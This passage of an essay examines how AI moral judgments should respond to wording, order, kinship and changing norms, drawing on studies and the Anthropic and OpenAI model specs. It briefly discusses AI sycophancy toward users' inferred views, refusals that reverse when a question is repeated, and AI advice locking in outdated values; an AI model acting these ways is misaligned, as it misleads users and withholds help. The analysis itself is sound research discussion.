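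No people judged the retold stories, so the study can't show that the models were more changeable than human readers. Some of the changes to the stories may also be relevant to blame. Models blamed the narrator more when the story included the opinion "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", and often when it included the narrator's own opinion that they had done nothing wrong. But models also blamed the narrator more after "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which is a fact about the narrator's conduct that many people would count too. Changing the point of view falls between these cases, since a reader may reasonably suspect that someone telling their own story has left out the other side.

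Oh and Demberg studied choices about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare, and concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models do not hold up. That conclusion may go too far for studies that average over many wordings, but it is a good reason to distrust a shift measured with only one wording.

### Biases that people have too

People also show order effects, which makes these effects in models harder to dismiss. When people have a bias, a developer has to choose between making the AI's judgments shift as people's do and making them correct.

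Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked language models to advise on realistic moral dilemmas or to answer as a participant would. According to an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the first study compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models usually endorsed doing nothing over acting. People also lean this way, which psychologists call omission bias, but less strongly. A second study with 490 people found the same.

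That study also found a bias that people didn't have. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model with this bias leans towards advising against smuggling when asked "Should I smuggle the medicine?" and towards advising it when asked "Should I refuse to smuggle the medicine?" People's answers barely shift between the two wordings, and the correct shift is exactly zero, so matching people and answering correctly require almost the same thing here, and the model does neither.

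The targets differ for omission bias. If people approve 20 points less often when an outcome requires an action than when it requires only inaction, and a model approves 40 points less often, a developer aiming for change agreement would halve the model's shift. Someone who thinks the difference between acting and not acting doesn't matter morally would want to remove the shift altogether. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it would keep some of it, and might not regard the 20 points as a bias. The human data can show that the model over-reacts relative to people, but not which of these moral views is correct.

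### Four possible targets

The simplest target is people's actual shifts. Researchers can measure them, and developers who use them don't have to impose their own moral theory on everyone else. An AI that shifts as people do is also easier for people to predict. But people's actual shifts include their prejudices and mistakes, and the average shift may not match anyone's. In the imaginary medicine example, approval rises from 20% to 60%. Suppose half the population thinks family ties should make no difference, so its approval stays at 20%, while the other half's approval rises from 20% to 100%. An AI that shifts by the average of 40 points gives kinship too much weight for the first group and too little for the second.

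An AI could instead adapt to each user and shift by 80 points for some and not at all for others. That seems right for decisions about the user's own life. It is harder to defend when somebody else suffers the consequences. An AI that infers the user's moral views and repeats them as advice is also close to the sycophancy that Tennant and colleagues describe.

Another option is for an AI to copy the shifts that people would still accept after reflection. It would copy the effect of kinship if people stand by it, but not the effects of order and tiredness, which almost nobody defends. No one observes these shifts directly, but researchers could show people both versions of a case with their own two answers, then let them revise. The wish to look consistent was earlier a reason to show each person only one version, but here it is partly the purpose, though some people will make their answers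 match just to avoid embarrassment. Reflection may not produce agreement either, since two people can think for a long time about whether a parent may break the law for a child and disagree more than before.

Fixed rules avoid the measurement problem. In the simple model, a rule against smuggling sets w to zero, so no story about a sick daughter, true or false, changes the verdict. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists further advantages. Rules are more transparent and predictable, and violations are easier to spot. But rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and following one rigidly can defeat its purpose.

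Rules also leave more to judgment than they appear to. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on work by Buyl and colleagues, who sorted comparisons in alignment data by whether the stated principles agreed on the better answer, conflicted, or didn't settle it. A large share fell into the last two groups, so someone had to decide which principle mattered more. Annotators sometimes disagreed even where the principles agreed. A developer who replaces human shifts with the rules "obey the law" and "protect children" still has to decide how much the AI's judgment should shift when the patient is a child, and the answer will depend on who decides.

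The AI could also decline to judge. When people are deeply divided, this leaves the decision with those who have to live with it, and it keeps one company's model from pushing millions of users in the same direction. But it also leaves some users without the help they needed, and Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" from Anthropic's perspective. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet occasionally refused to answer a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences, but they answered after a standard follow-up request. If an AI refuses and then answers because the user repeated the question, its response has again shifted without a reason.

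An AI can ask who the patient is, or explain what would favor each decision, instead of giving a verdict or refusing to answer. Razeghi points out that datasets of fixed answers can't record how often a model chooses to ask, so a test of change agreement that allows only yes or no will miss this too.

None of these targets suits every shift. I think reflection is the best standard for circumstances like kinship, where people have reasons for the shift but disagree about how much those reasons matter, and that people's actual shifts are the best available evidence of what reflection would support. Order and wording should not shift an AI's judgments at all, even where they shift people's. Rules make most sense where a mistake would be catastrophic or where users have a strong incentive to lie.

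### What developers say

Anthropic's stated approach is close to this mixture. Askell and colleagues generally favour good values and judgment over strict rules. They reserve firm rules for cases where errors would be very harmful, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. One reason they favour judgment is that training Claude to follow a rule meant for one set of circumstances could distort its judgments in many others. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

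The exceptions resemble what Sen called basic judgments. Claude should never cross certain hard constraints, and it should not undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning. Anthropic wants these judgments not to shift at all, even in response to good arguments, because Claude's values may be flawed in ways that neither it nor anyone else has noticed.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that following specific instructions is not enough as models take on more consequential work, and that models must also understand what people intend and value. They can then judge well in situations the instructions don't cover, without overriding what people want or evading their oversight. The revision also adds guidance on using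 context and makes following relevant social norms the default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new text about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and can raise these points, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under this rule, the model in the medicine case may ask a parent to consider the risk of arrest, but it shouldn't act on a guess that the parent would change their mind. This answers part of the objection to reflection as a target, because the person does the reflecting. The rule gives less guidance when the model must act alone, or when the people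 affected aren't the ones giving the instructions.

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". "Good judgment" is also hard to check. Two models could both weigh kinship thoughtfully, with one shifting by 5 points and the other by 50, and these passages give no basis for preferring either.

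### When norms change

A human shift measured today may be out of date in ten years. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to ask what happens when everyone has a personal AI that learns their values and also influences them. Let V be a person's values, M the AI's estimate of them, and E the values that best fit current conditions. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, each step works like this:

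new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + μ(E − V)

Here λ is how fast the AI updates its estimate, α is how strongly it pulls the person towards that estimate, and μ is how fast the person learns from their surroundings. If conditions drift by a steady amount u per step, all three eventually move at the same speed. The AI's estimate then trails the person by u/λ, and putting this into the second equation gives

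distance between E and V = (u/μ) × (1 + α/λ)

With u = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, a person without AI influence trails conditions by 0.10. An AI with α = 0.2 that updates slowly, at λ = 0.05, increases the gap to 0.50. If it updates ten times faster, the gap is only 0.14. An AI that influences people based on an outdated view of their values can therefore delay their adaptation, a risk that Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in. Users might not notice, because in the model they trust an AI that agrees with them, even when both are out of step with current conditions.

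These numbers are only illustrations, and the model assumes that some set of values fits the conditions best. Real norms can also change for the worse, and an AI that followed every new norm would adopt the bad ones as quickly as the good ones. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that people ought to adapt, and they accept that resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary.

Copying shifts in human judgment also becomes partly circular once people take moral advice from AI. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If AI advice can change moral judgments similarly, human answers collected later will partly reflect earlier models. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping dated records of human judgments on the same cases and recording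 how much the respondents use AI.

Before deciding whether to follow a change, a developer needs to know what has changed. Suppose that over ten years, approval of smuggling the medicine falls from 20% to 14% for the stranger and from 60% to 28% for the child. People may care less about the benefit, or counterfeits may have become common, so that the medicine works half as often. In the simple model of a judge, halving the weight w has the same effect as halving the benefit b, because only their product matters. The new percentages therefore fit both explanations equally well, and collecting more answers to the same question would not show which is right.

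Fixing the facts would help show whether circumstances or values changed. If both surveys had included a version stating that the medicine is genuine and how often it works, b would be the same in both years. Approval in that version should stay at its old level if only the circumstances changed, and fall if people's values did. Respondents may not fully believe the vignette, so researchers should also ask them how likely they think the medicine is to work.

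If counterfeit medicine explains the fall, an AI that already responds to the medicine's quality needs only the new facts, not retraining. If people have come to care less about a sick child, the developer has to decide whether the AI should copy that shift, which is a moral choice that the survey results can't settle.
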